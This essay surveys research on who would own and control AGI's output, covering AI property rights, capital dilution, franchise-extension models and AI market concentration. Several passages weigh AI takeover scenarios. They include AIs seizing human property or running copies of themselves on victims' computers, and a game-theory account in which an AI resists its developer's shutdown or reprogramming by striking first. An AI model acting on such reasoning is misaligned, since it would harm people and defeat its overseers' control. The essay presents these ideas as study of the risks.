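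Assadi's main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. He cites Russia's War Communism, when the Bolsheviks took over industry and requisitioned grain. In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 48), he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so seizures can't account for the whole collapse.

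The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could decide whose property to take based on usefulness, taking everything from idle humans and leaving every working AI alone. Assadi answered that today's working AIs will also become obsolete when better ones arrive. If they have saved for that day, a rule that the idle lose their property threatens them too.

Filan then imagined a top class of AIs that would never become obsolete and did 60 per cent of the work, while weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi thought that robbing the humans would still frighten the weaker AIs, who might strike or demand higher wages. But the top AIs, unlike human conquerors, could run copies of themselves on their victims' computers. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the victims could threaten to destroy theirs rather than give them up. The two agreed that this was an open question,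 which depends on how well future owners protect their data centres.

People's treatment of animals is a harder problem for Assadi. He argued that humans don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, whereas people and AIs can talk. He also noted that Amazon is much better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his stall. Filan pointed out that pigs don't want to die but people eat them anyway, and that the prospect of powerful AI hasn't made most people treat pigs better in the hope of setting a good example. Assadi replied that pigs can't reciprocate and that few people have thought about AI in this way, while AIs will certainly know that successors are coming.

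Assadi says his argument needs many AIs and a gradual transition, because a single system that could defeat humanity and rebuild industry alone would have no one to reassure. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software, at 5 to 10 per cent. This estimate depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. From noisy historical data, Assadi infers about even odds that *r* exceeds 1. He then lowers the odds because an explosion would leave too little time to build many more chips or collect much new data. His conclusion is much weaker for a reader who puts the chance of an explosion nearer to one in two.

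He also tests the argument against colonial history. Tasmania is his clearest case of a total seizure that may have benefited the people who carried it out. The colonists and the Tasmanians shared no legal system, and the Tasmanians had no central authority to negotiate with. Assadi concludes that AIs are most dangerous if they form a separate, powerful society that meets ours suddenly. The Cherokees are a more awkward example, because Andrew Jackson's administration removed them even though they had treaties with the United States and had taken up settled farming. Assadi attributes this to racism and to the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land, and says it made later wars with other tribes more costly for Americans. That may be right, but the Cherokees still lost their land, and a seizure can ruin its victims even if it is a mistake for the people who carry it out.

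Filan also asked why anyone would pay to build an AI that keeps its own wages. Assadi answered that developers would train it to hand over most of its wages, and that they could keep a partial stake in its earnings. But a developer who can train an AI to give up its wages can probably also train it to help rob people. While developers have that power, owners face the problem of AI that obeys a few people, and giving the AI property rights does little to protect those owners. Assadi sees his proposal as protection for later, when the values of successive AIs have drifted from what their makers intended.

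### Giving AIs a reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein use game theory to reach a similar proposal. They treat humans and AIs as two sides in a conflict. Under present law an AI belongs to its developer, who has good reason to switch off or reprogram a system with the wrong goals. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and each side does best by striking first.

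Suppose, with invented numbers, each side gets 5 if both keep the peace and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other keeps the peace (8 instead of 5) or attacks (2 instead of 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up with 2 although they could have had 5.

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. An AI might sell a cancer cure for computing time, and billions of such bargains would make peace valuable. If future trade adds 20 to each side's payoff from peace, mutual peace brings each side 25, while a surprise attack still brings the attacker 8. Two sides that trust each other then have no reason to fight, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (2 rather than 0).

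The 20 points disappear if people have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to keep some value for longer than many people think, because AIs' own time may become too valuable to spend on simple tasks. That value could be small, however, given Restrepo's ceiling on wages, which is set by the cost of computing power. Renting out land or data centres helps less than it seems to, because an AI strong enough to seize them gains nothing by paying rent unless seizing them would harm it in some other way. This is why Assadi tries not to rely on human labour at all.

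A right to own property is worth little to an AI whose developer can rewrite its goals at any time. To make the bargain credible, developers would have to give up some of that power, and with it part of their control over AGI.

Patel has made a more optimistic version of the case. He starts from thousands of firms that gradually become mixtures of human and AI workers, rather than from a single superintelligence. People would begin with the factories, power contracts and money, so AIs that worked within human law would grow faster than any that tried to build a separate economy in the desert. He compares the eventual arrangement to American taxpayers supporting the old. He estimates that someone with a six-figure salary gives roughly 20 per cent of it to retirees, mainly because paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. At a tax rate of 99 per cent, people might well leave,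 and Patel thinks AIs would too.

Retirees have some protections that the comparison leaves out. They vote, and most of the workers who support them expect to retire one day. Assadi's point about obsolescence is meant to show that AIs would have a similar reason to honour owners' claims. The head start Patel describes shrinks as AIs build their own factories and power stations, so it is most useful if people use it early to establish laws that AIs will later be worse off abandoning.

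Human owners would lose something under any of these schemes. If AIs kept their earnings, a share in an AI company would no longer be a claim on everything its systems produced. People could still own land, chip makers and other companies, as Assadi notes. But Zvi argues that if the law let AIs own capital, they would end up with all of it, because they would earn the best returns.

### Claims that survive but shrink

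In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the blogger Beren argues that human owners of capital could lose power without any theft. He assumes that peace holds, markets work and humans own all the capital at the start. He compares these owners to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when industrialisation began. Within one or two centuries it had lost its dominance, in many countries peacefully.

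Land earned far less than factories, and an industrialist could start with a small loan and reinvest the profits. An aristocrat who tried to buy a piece of everything would have struggled to find the new firms in time. Index funds have the same weakness today because they mostly hold companies that are already large. Landlords couldn't take the gains through higher rents either. They knew what a field would yield to a farmer but not what a factory on it would earn, so they couldn't charge the most the factory owner would have paid.

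Beren expects independent AIs to gain on human owners in the same way, and small losses would compound. If the original owners keep 99 per cent of the economy's value in each round of investment, their share falls below half after 69 rounds. He thinks they would probably keep less than 50 per cent per round. At 50 per cent, their share would fall below 1 per cent after seven rounds, and faster growth would make each round shorter.

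This contradicts Trammell and Patel, who expect the people who start richest to end up owning nearly everything. Both arguments assume that the law protects property. They differ over whether the AIs that find and run the new businesses belong to people, as in Trammell and Patel's account, or work for themselves, as in Beren's. A commenter on Beren's essay made the same point, arguing that if AIs could be made fully loyal, owners with a given percentage of the capital would have the same percentage of the new industrialists and workers working for them. No wealth would then pass to the AIs, though some could still pass to other people, such as founders. Beren notes that investors have little practical control over managers even now, and expects them to have less over companies that AIs run too fast for shareholders to follow.

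Other readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. The reply was that this counts only the families who kept their estates through revolution and land reform. Beren doesn't predict poverty, since he thinks the descendants of aristocrats often live better than their ancestors did, and that people's incomes could rise enormously even as their share of the economy fell towards zero. In that future, saving for AGI would have been sensible, but savers would still have lost their influence over what AGI was used for.

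### Small holdings and other people's generosity

If AGI makes the world rich enough, even a badly diluted claim might be plenty. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander imagined thousandfold annual returns in the first years of superintelligence. At that rate, someone who invested half of a $50,000 UBI would have $25 million a year later. This depends on somebody paying the UBI and honouring the investment, but not on having savings from before AGI.

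Alexander went further in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, arguing that people could do well with no claim at all. He describes the outcomes in which oligarchs take everything as a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and plenty for everyone. Even then, he tells worried Silicon Valley professionals, they would be fine, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. At worst, he says, they would get a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander is partly joking, but the arithmetic is correct, since a tenth of the 400 billion stars he estimates are in our galaxy would be five for each of eight billion people.

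The strong part of this argument is the size of the fortune, because a gift that would be a serious sacrifice for a rich person today might be trivial for a far richer owner in the future. If there were hundreds of independent fortunes, a single generous owner could provide for everyone. With only one controller, whether others were provided for would depend on that person's character, and Amodei's pledge would not help if the controller were someone else.

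Unlike a right, a pledge also can't be enforced if the giver changes his mind. A shareholder can sue for a declared dividend that isn't paid, at least while courts work, but nobody could sue Amodei for a moon he had pledged. He could make the gift binding by transferring the assets permanently, but the new owners would then need protection. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out how hard it would be to provide this across space. If an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years.

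On Earth, a controller who gives people their income can also attach conditions to it. He might pay less to those who criticise him, or stop paying those who organise against him. Most recipients would probably see the risk and keep quiet, however large the payments were.

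## Political models: why rulers share income when they need workers

Powerful people have shared their income partly because they needed other people's work, not only out of generosity. A king who needs soldiers has to feed them, and a factory owner loses money when the workers strike. Being needed gives people who own nothing some influence over *T*, the transfers they receive in the income formula. The distribution version of the claim depends partly on whether they would keep that influence once nobody needed their work.

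### Why elites gave up the vote

A small elite governed Britain in 1830. It gave more people the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, even though the rich could expect poorer voters to tax them. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent by 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argued that the elite extended the vote to prevent a revolution.

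The elite grant the vote instead of offering money because poor people can only threaten revolt now and then, and everyone knows that payments made under threat will stop once the threat passes. The vote lets the poor set taxes in quiet years too.

In the model, a fraction λ of the population is poor. A poor household earns *y*, and the average income is *Y*. A revolt always succeeds and gives the poor all the capital, but only a fraction μ of it survives the fighting. In most years μ is zero, so nobody revolts. With probability *q* the year is a dangerous one and μ is high. The highest workable tax rate is τ, because above it owners would move their capital into home production that the state can't tax. Finally, β is the weight people give to next year's money relative to this year's. Written as yearly incomes, the condition for giving up the vote is:

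**(1 − τ)y + τY − β(1 − q)τ(Y − y) < μY/λ < (1 − τ)y + τY**

The left side is a poor household's expected income if the elite keeps power and pays the largest possible transfers, but only in years when revolt is a threat. The middle is its income after a revolt, and the right side is its income with the vote. The elite therefore extends the vote to the poor when temporary transfers wouldn't stop a revolt but the vote would.

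Suppose four fifths of households earn $50,000 and the rest earn $300,000, so the average is $100,000. Suppose also that the highest workable tax rate is 50 per cent, a revolt destroys half the capital, and people value a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

| Outcome | Poor household's yearly income |
|---|---|
| No concession | $50,000 |
| Transfers in dangerous years, one year in 20 | $53,625 |
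| Revolt | $62,500 |
| Transfers in dangerous years, one year in two | $63,750 |
| The vote | $75,000 |

Extending the vote to the poor would cut a rich household's income to $200,000, but a revolt would leave it with nothing. If dangerous years are rare, the elite extends the vote. If they come every other year, the poor can rely on frequent transfers, so the elite keeps its power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state without full democracy while Britain and France extended the vote.

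The exact threshold needs care. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction under the same title, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. One difficulty is that households may accept a transfer now if they expect to win the vote next time. In the example, if dangerous years came one year in ten, households would value this combination at about $64,300 a year, which is more than a revolt would bring, so the elite could delay the vote. If they came one year in 20, the value would be about $60,300, and households would revolt.

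### When workers have less to withhold

In this model, the elite fears losing its property, and nobody goes on strike. Adding strikes to the model helps show what might happen when rulers stop needing labour. Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year and its workers can organise about once in a generation. They don't believe promises of future transfers, so they strike until they get the vote, which would cost the rulers $25 billion a year in taxes.

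If striking workers can withhold 60 per cent of output, refusing them the vote costs the rulers $60 billion a year, leaving aside the wages they save, so the rulers concede. If machines do most of the work and the workers can withhold only 5 per cent, refusing costs $5 billion a year. The rulers then refuse the vote and would pay at most $5 billion a year to end the strike.

Revolt works differently, because AGI could make it more attractive. In the original example, with the same average income, poor households earning $65,000 would gain nothing by revolting, so the elite could refuse all concessions. At $50,000, they would revolt unless they got the vote. Below $25,000, they would revolt even if they got it. If AGI took away people's wages and changed nothing else, the elite would have more reason to make concessions.

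The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if revolts would fail. If failed rebels end up with nothing, households that earn $50,000 would revolt only if their chance of success were at least 80 per cent. If their income fell to $20,000, they would revolt at any chance above 32 per cent. Rulers who had automated the economy but still relied on human soldiers might face a more dangerous public than before.

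### A test from the English countryside

The Swing riots began among farm labourers in Kent in August 1830 and spread across much of England. Aidt and Franck (2015) used these riots to test the theory in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*. England held one general election just before the worst of the riots and another in the spring of 1831, which was effectively a referendum on widening the vote. The Whigs supported reform and nearly all the Tories opposed it.

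Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. After adjusting for earlier Whig support, local occupations and other differences, they found that each extra nearby riot was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the Whigs' share of seats. In the quarter of constituencies with the most riots nearby, the Whig share was 5.2 points higher than in the quarter with the fewest.

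The number of riots had no significant relationship with the 1830 result, which suggests that riots didn't simply break out in places already turning towards reform. Because the riots spread along the roads from the village of Sevenoaks, Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect from each constituency's travel time to Sevenoaks, which the 1831 vote couldn't have influenced. They got a larger figure.

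The Whigs' share of seats rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent between the elections. Using their basic estimate, Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots. But their figures give 38 per cent (5.2 of 13.7 points), and even that compares the most affected places with the least affected ones. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the evidence that the riots helped the Whigs is fairly convincing.

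The result fits the theory less well in another way, because the rioters didn't get the vote. The 1832 reform gave it to better-off householders and tenants, raising the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent. Frightened voters apparently shared power with the people just below them, perhaps to gain allies against the labourers.

Historians and economists also disagree about how much fear mattered. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck studied the House of Commons vote of March 1831, when the reform bill passed by 302 to 301, and found that petitions and peaceful meetings influenced members more than violence did. Urban unrest had some effect and rural unrest had none. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, see the reform as part of an effort to constrain the executive, which made it possible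 to expand the police. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread the prime minister, Earl Grey, whom they quote as "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

Evidence from other countries gives the theory some support. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands adopted democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and rivalry within the elite probably contributed too, especially to votes for women. This matters for AGI because a petition or a change in values can work even if nobody needs the petitioners' labour.

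### Is democracy a product of industry?

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, applied this kind of theory to automation. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only about 200 of them. Garfinkel suspects that industrialization made it common. A car factory is harder to divide among the poor than an estate, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also gained from educated workers, so they had less reason to oppose paying for schools. Crowded cities and mass armies made refusing reform more dangerous.

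Full automation would undo most of this. Owners would gain nothing from schools, and people couldn't put pressure on the state by striking or resisting conscription. Many would live on welfare and might demand far more redistribution, since nobody could say that the rich had earned their money by working. Garfinkel gave about a four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live in democracies. He later cautioned against treating the number as rigorous. He also notes that some long trends do last. Christianity and Islam, for example, have kept spreading for many centuries.

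High taxes might do less damage after AGI than they do now. Heavy taxes on wages may discourage people from working, but if machines do the work, taxing their owners can't have that effect. It could still discourage saving and leave the country with fewer machines, which was Albrecht's objection to taxing capital. But even a selfish elite that only wanted to avoid unrest would find it cheaper to buy off the public.

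### Carvalho's three mechanisms

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho sets out three mechanisms by which advances in AI could lead to a much worse outcome, a political disaster. He calls this a tail risk rather than a forecast.

Economic concentration becomes political power. Governments want growth and fear falling behind China, so they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules on land, energy and data, then fund them and protect their secrets. With cheap financing and lighter regulation, the companies buy up their suppliers and customers. Other firms reorganise around AI and then have to accept higher prices.

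Income tax revenue also falls just as more people need support. To replace it, the government has to make a deal with the AI companies, which gives them a say in public spending. Carvalho warns that the companies could also cut off a foreign country's AI, which would be equivalent to a national strike there. In the earlier strike example, the AI's controllers would then be the ones able to withhold 60 per cent of output. This mechanism depends on a few companies staying ahead, which Carvalho thought had become less likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025.

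Classes could stop depending on each other even if many companies sold AGI. A feudal lord was far richer than his peasants, but he needed them to grow his food, and he also needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. An owner of capable robots might not need anyone else's labor. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which cook, clean and farm for the family. The family sells nothing and pays no wages, so it no longer pays corporate, payroll or sales tax. He concludes that elites would have no incentive to support a universal basic income and might also close public schools and hospitals.

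The factory is an example of the untaxed home production in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. If owners could keep 90 per cent of their capital's output by avoiding the market, the highest workable tax would be 10 per cent. The vote would then raise a poor household's income from $50,000 to only $55,000, which is less than it could get by revolting. A government could respond by taxing the land and robots instead of sales and wages. Robots and factories are hard to hide, but the government might lack the power to collect the tax.

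**Human skill falls.** Suppose a coding program improves from beating half of human competitors to beating 85 per cent of them. A student who hears this has less reason to learn to code. Because fewer people in the next generation become good at coding, the same program might beat 95 per cent of human competitors without improving further. Companies then use the program more, and even fewer people learn to code.

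Carvalho also gives a counterexample. After a program beat one of the best players of the board game Go in 2016, people studied its moves and improved, and in 2023 a human beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. The third mechanism matters most before AGI, because workers whose skills are declining lose their bargaining power sooner. After AGI, employers wouldn't need those skills, but people who had lost them would find it harder to judge what the systems were doing.

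### The pensioner objection

Rich countries still support pensioners and disabled people, so elites don't pay only for people whose work they need. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour it doesn't consider very valuable. They see no law of nature that would stop this from continuing indefinitely.

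Trammell and Ho also explain how redistribution could continue without much generosity. A rich person who cheats on his taxes faces courts funded by all the other taxpayers. Each taxpayer keeps paying because the others would punish him if he stopped. After AGI, robot owners who valued one another's cooperation could maintain the same arrangement. But they add that it might break down after a shock, or if the wealthy renegotiated it among themselves.

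This is a serious objection to Carvalho's view that elites would have no incentive to help, but it is weaker as evidence about a world where hardly anyone works. Pensioners and disabled people today are a minority, and many have relatives whose work and votes the government needs. After AGI, almost everyone outside the controlling group could be in the same position as them, with no large working population to take their side.

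Zvi argued, however, that supporting people could become very cheap. The objection is therefore a better reason to expect people to receive a decent minimum than a large share of what AGI produces. Receiving support also would not give people a say in what the systems do, so the objection does not answer the version of the claim about use.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the military and obey most laws without being forced to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence keeps states roughly in line with what people want, perhaps more than elections do. States that live on oil revenue already need their citizens less. AI companies' profits could have a similar effect on many more governments.

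Voters could lose most of their influence over the law even if elections continued, because politicians might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. A UBI could make this worse, because people who live on government payments lose the leverage that taxpayers have over a government that needs their taxes.

A ruler who wants to jail his opponents or ignore an election also needs police officers, clerks, judges and soldiers. Some of them might refuse, warn the victims or tell the press, and a ruler who expects this may never give the order. These officials and soldiers have families among the public, so he risks losing their loyalty if he treats the public too badly. If AI systems took over these jobs, this limit on rulers would disappear unless the systems also refused unlawful orders, which would be up to whoever controlled them.

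Surveillance can weaken the public's power much sooner. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduce unrest. In the model's terms, these governments have found a cheaper alternative to concessions, although they still need human police to make the arrests.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In their scenario, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and almost nothing counteracts this. Jedlička argues that people will react to what they expect from AI as well as to what it has already done, just as bank customers who expect a failure can cause one by withdrawing their money. Workers who foresee losing their bargaining power could use it while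 they still have it. Resistance has both succeeded and failed in the past, so this possibility makes the outcome less certain but doesn't guarantee a good one.

People might also keep some power to disrupt the economy after their labour has lost its value. Trammell and Ho discuss giving each citizen some productive equipment with a switch to shut it down. Shutting down the equipment would work like a strike. In the earlier example, such switches could raise the share of output that people can withhold from 5 per cent back towards 60 per cent. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly. People would need to win this arrangement before AGI, because controllers would have little reason to agree to it afterwards.

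The vote may be hard to take away once people have it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that it never is, on the grounds that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that areas that gained representation in 1832 went on to send more petitions, partly because civil society there became better organised, so having political rights can help people defend them. But Acemoglu and Robinson note in *Theory of Political Transitions* that Latin America has had many military coups aimed at reducing redistribution. A ruler with an automated army would not need the willing soldiers that those coups required.

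### What could be checked before AGI

Researchers could already test whether people lose political influence as their work becomes less valuable. They could adapt Aidt and Franck's design by comparing regions that had similar unrest but depended on local workers to different degrees. If the theory is right, governments should offer more concessions where they need the workers and buy more surveillance where they don't. Strikers should also win less in heavily automated industries than in similar industries that still rely on people.

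Public spending is another test. Carvalho's second mechanism implies that support for public schools, health care and unemployment benefits will weaken as employers need fewer people, while the pensioner objection implies that it won't. Cuts would be stronger evidence than steady spending, because they would come while most people still had jobs and votes. Steady spending might reflect the bargaining power those people still had.

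The claim about skill is easier to check. In fields where AI is already strong, researchers could have people take the same tests every year without using AI. Carvalho's argument implies that each new group of students will do worse, while the experience of Go players suggests that some will do better.

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to track labour's and AI's shares of national income, how much AI systems do in lawmaking, courts and security forces, and how much elections still influence policy. The influence of elections is the hardest to measure. Researchers could record what a majority of voters wanted before each major decision, calculate how often they got it, and see whether that share falls fastest in the countries that have automated the most government work.

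## Market-structure studies: whether control would end up in few hands

If one AGI company refuses or overcharges a customer, the customer can go to another, if another exists. The use version of the claim would therefore be much weaker if many independent companies sold AGI. Whether they would depends on training costs, the supply of chips and how quickly rivals can copy a leader.

### What people who own nothing gain from more sellers

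Suppose an AGI service costs 2 per unit to supply, and buyers will pay a price of P = 10 − Q, where Q is the number of units sold. Each buyer gains the difference between the most they would have paid and the price. A single seller earns the most by supplying 4 units at a price of 6, which leaves buyers with a total gain of 8. Two sellers who each choose how much to supply, taking the other's amount as given, supply 5.33 units in total. Full competition pushes the price down to the supply cost of 2.

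| Sellers | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 28.4 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 31.1 |
| Full competition | 2.00 | 0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |

Shareholders get some of the monopolist's profit back. Households without shares have only the buyers' gain, which is four times as large under full competition as under monopoly. They receive this gain through the price, so it doesn't depend on anyone's generosity. A government could get a similar result by taxing 90 per cent of the monopolist's profit and giving the money to buyers, who would then have 22.4. But the government would have to be willing and able to tax the company.

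Low prices only help people who have some money. The number of sellers also doesn't fully determine the price. Two sellers who secretly act as one would charge 6, while two who keep undercutting each other on identical products could end up at 2. A monopolist who knew the most each customer would pay, and could charge it, could take the whole surplus of 32.

Before AGI, most buyers also work, and a monopolist affects their wages. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) built a general-equilibrium model, in which wages, prices and output adjust to one another. AI can replace some workers, such as customer-service staff. Engineers build AI and also do other work alongside it. Doctors and teachers use AI but neither build it nor compete with it. If AI producers compete, then as AI improves, the replaceable workers' wages fall, doctors' and teachers' wages rise in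 line with national output, and engineers' wages rise faster.

A monopolist charges more for AI than competing firms would, so other firms adopt it more slowly. Fewer workers lose their jobs to AI, fewer engineers get work building it, and the wage gap between the two groups is narrower. Someone with a replaceable job and no shares might therefore prefer the monopoly for a while. But the economy produces less, so there is less surplus to compensate the people AI makes worse off.

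Jackson and Kanik also worked out which taxes could keep replaceable workers at their old level of consumption. When firms first adopt AI, the monopolist's profit grows more slowly than these workers' losses, so the state has to tax the engineers as well. Later the profit exceeds the losses, so a profit tax is enough. Under competition there is no monopoly profit to tax, so the engineers pay throughout, at a rate that rises and then falls. Sharing AI's gains equally among all workers would require a rate that keeps rising.

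AGI would remove much of this tax base. Engineers and doctors would also become replaceable, and the state would have to tax profits, land or the use of AI instead. The model therefore applies better to the years before AGI than to those after it.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Railways are an example, because a second line between the same towns means paying for the track twice. Similarly, training a leading AI model is expensive, but each answer it produces costs little. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman add in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that monopolies or small groups of firms already dominate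 parts of the AI supply chain.

In the example above, suppose a company must spend 9 on training before it can sell anything. A single seller can cover this from its profit of 16. With two sellers, each would earn only 7.1, so the second stays out. Everyone's combined gains, minus training costs, are 15 with one seller and about 10 with two, so a planner who cared only about the total would choose one. Households without shares would still do better with two, if someone else covered the losses.

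Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that training costs fall too quickly for such a monopoly to last. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, the example changes quickly:

| Months after the leader's model | Cost of matching it | Sellers the market can support | Price | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
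| 0 | 9.0 | 1 | 6.00 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 2 | 4.67 | 14.2 |
| 16 | 2.25 | 4 | 3.60 | 20.5 |
| 24 | 1.125 | 6 | 3.14 | 23.5 |

By then the leader will have a newer model, but it can charge monopoly prices only for what the cheap copies can't do. Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, from late 2024, which outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, while GPT-4 had cost over $100 million. Critics objected that the $5 million left out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

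They also compare training costs with the size of the market. GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, but OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and was spending perhaps $5 billion a year on running its models. Google's early lead did not protect it either. In 2017 it had the money and the data centres, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

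User data could still favour a single company, because a popular model collects more data, improves and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib think this matters much less than it did. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. Good problems therefore matter more than a large number of users. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies with closed models could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to users' feedback, which would bring back the advantage of having the most users.

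Barnett (2026) also sees the large AI platforms facing significant competition from each other and from specialised developers, and finds little basis for antitrust action at this stage. Both assessments are more convincing about the present market than about AGI, because they depend on trailing developers continuing to catch up.

If they do catch up, owning AI companies may not pay well. In one of Goldstein and Salib's scenarios, world output reaches $672 trillion by 2045 and four AI companies take in $10 trillion each. Competition holds their profit margins to 1 per cent, so together they earn $400 billion. In the income formula from the first section, a household that owned five billionths of these companies would get $2,000 of the profit, compared with $100,000 in the earlier example. Its savings would earn little, but it would benefit from cheap AI whether or not it had saved.

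### How far the followers are behind

The best available evidence on copying comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can't take back the copies or cut off access for people who have them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. On a broader index from the research group Epoch AI, the leading open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

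The lag is longer for some abilities. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models from six to seven months earlier. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide.

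These gaps are much smaller than they once were. On a combined scale from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5.

A lag of a few months matters more when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organisation that promotes open software, estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Together these figures mean that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If AI sped up research until the length doubled every month, the same lag would mean tasks 21 times as long, which would give the leader far more power.

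All these comparisons use only models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best model for its own research would be further ahead than they show.

### Leads that fade and leads that grow

A short lead can still become permanent if it helps the leader get further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, distinguishes a temporary head start from a "decisive economic advantage", which keeps growing until rivals can no longer catch up. Its model has two economic blocs, such as rival groups of countries, rather than two companies. Staff and ideas probably move more easily between companies in one city than between hostile blocs, so the results may exaggerate how long a company could stay ahead.

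In the simplest version, the leader has better AI and also uses it more widely. Rivals close both gaps by copying, but using AI teaches the leader how to improve it (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). If chips are plentiful, the lead grows when β times ρ is greater than the product of the rates at which rivals close the two gaps.

Suppose rivals would close 20 per cent of each gap a year, so the product of the two closing rates is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the lead eventually shrinks by about 10 per cent a year. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and the lead grows by about 10 per cent a year even though rivals copy as fast as before.

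Scarce chips can slow the leader by limiting how widely it uses its AI. But a leader with a higher income than its rival can also buy or build more chips, then use them to improve its AI and raise its income further. If this cycle is strong enough, the shortage protects the leader's position.

The strongest effect in the model comes from AI that speeds up its maker's research, because the technology gap can then widen even without wider use or more chips. Sytsma's highest value for this effect assumes that AI makes software research four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards the quality of a bloc's technology, and that rivals copy three quarters of the leader's extra gain. Under these assumptions, the gap widens by a factor of about 1.65 a year. The effect would disappear if rivals copied all of the gain, so the leader's ability to keep its methods secret matters as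 much as the speed of its research.

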